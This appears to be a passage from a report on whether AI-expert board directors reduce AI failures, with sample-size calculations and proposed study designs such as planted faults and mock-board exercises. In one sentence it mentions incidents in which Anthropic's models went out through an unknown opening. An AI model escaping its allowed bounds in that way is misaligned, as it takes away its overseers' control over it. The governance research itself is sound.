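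Other results depend on conditions that mostly don't hold for AI. IT experts on audit committees were associated with fewer weaknesses in financial controls, but auditors test those controls every year against settled standards. The result might extend to a model that a bank uses to estimate loan losses in its accounts, since auditors examine those estimates, but it is much less likely to extend to a chatbot. The European Central Bank's finding of less downtime at banks with more IT experts might apply to keeping an AI service running, but not to the accuracy of its answers.

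The reported reductions in phishing and misconfiguration attacks are even less likely to apply. The proposed explanation was that directors with IT degrees make employees more careful, and more careful employees would do little to change how a model behaves. The misconfiguration result is also a poor match for the Anthropic incidents, even though those began with a misconfiguration too. The study counted outside attackers who exploited a company's wrong security settings, whereas in these incidents Anthropic's own models went out through an opening that nobody knew about.

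Several findings are too weak to apply to other settings, including to predict what an AI-expert director would do, because a few cases more or fewer would change them. They include the phishing and misconfiguration results, the higher odds of a breach at companies with a technology committee, and the 2017 results on executives with IT backgrounds.

### How many companies a direct study would need

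The obvious remedy is to compare AI failures at companies with and without AI-expert directors. Suppose that 2% of companies without such a director have a serious failure each year, and that an expert cuts this to 1%. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the number of firm-years that researchers need in each group is approximately

7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)²
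= 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the usual significance threshold and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detecting the difference. The terms in parentheses measure how much each group's failure rate varies by chance. With 2,300 firm-years in each group, researchers would expect about 46 failures in the group without experts and 23 in the group with them.

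There are too few leading AI developers to supply that much data. With six companies, three of which had an expert on the board, the study would take about 770 years. It would be shorter if failures were more frequent, but still too long. If an expert cut the yearly chance of a serious incident from 50% to 25%, an enormous effect, each group would need about 55 firm-years, or 18 years of data from the same six companies. By then, the models and what counts as expertise would have changed many times.

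Counting every minor incident doesn't solve the problem either, because there are still only six companies. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so even if experts make no difference, the three companies that have them will have the fewest incidents one time in 20 and the most incidents one time in 20. Chance alone would therefore separate the two groups completely, in one direction or the other, one time in ten.

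The wider group of companies that use AI is more promising. This table uses the expertise counts from Axios and MSCI, and assumes for simplicity that every company faces the same risk:

| Companies compared | Boards with and without an AI expert | Years of data to detect a fall from 2% to 1% | Years to detect a fall from 2% to 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six leading developers (invented split) | 3 and 3 | 770 | 3,600 |
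| S&P 500 | 65 and 435 | 15 | 85 |
| MSCI's sample | 280 and 840 | 5 | 24 |

Five years is feasible, but the last column is more realistic. If half of the directors GPT-5 labeled as experts are not experts, and only real experts halve the risk, the average failure rate on "expert" boards will be 1.5% instead of 1%. Several years of data from one company also provide less information than the same number of years spread across different companies, so the true requirements are higher.

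Allmendinger and colleagues have published their matched incidents and filings, and researchers could add data on directors. They would first have to add companies without incidents, since the dataset includes only companies with at least one. They would also need to keep a few large companies from dominating the results, because Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents.

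### What researchers could study instead

For the leading developers, tracing individual warnings makes more sense than comparing failure rates. Board minutes and papers could show when a safety concern reached the directors, who asked about it and what managers did next, and an outside investigator might be able to obtain them. In 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation of its incidents. The agreement gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. Future agreements could also cover what the board knew.

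Near misses are more common than disasters, so researchers need fewer companies to study them. If 40% of companies without an expert had a near miss each year, and experts reduced this to 30%, about 350 firm-years in each group would be enough to detect the difference. But counts of near misses depend even more on detection than counts of breaches do, because a careless company may not notice the near misses that a careful one would record.

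Planted faults would avoid that problem. A company could put a harmless error into a test system without telling the staff who monitor it, then record whether they find it and how long the board takes to hear of it. Because the researchers would know how many faults there were, a higher count of faults found could only mean better detection. They could run the trial before and after an AI expert joined the board, though other changes might also affect the result.

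Exercises could test directors' judgment directly. Brown (2026), in *The Board's Role in an AI Incident*, recommends rehearsing AI failures to see whether managers know when to alert the board, which committee takes charge and whether anyone keeps proper records. The most useful failure to rehearse would be an ambiguous one, such as a model's error rate rising slowly without crossing any official limit. Researchers could run the exercise with mock boards, like those suggested for cybersecurity, and record which ones ask for an independent check.

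If 40% of the boards without an expert and 80% of those with one asked for the check, about 20 boards in each group would be enough to detect the difference. With six people per board, the experiment would need 240 participants, including 20 AI experts. That is a lot of directors to recruit, but a study of rare failures would need far more firm-years.
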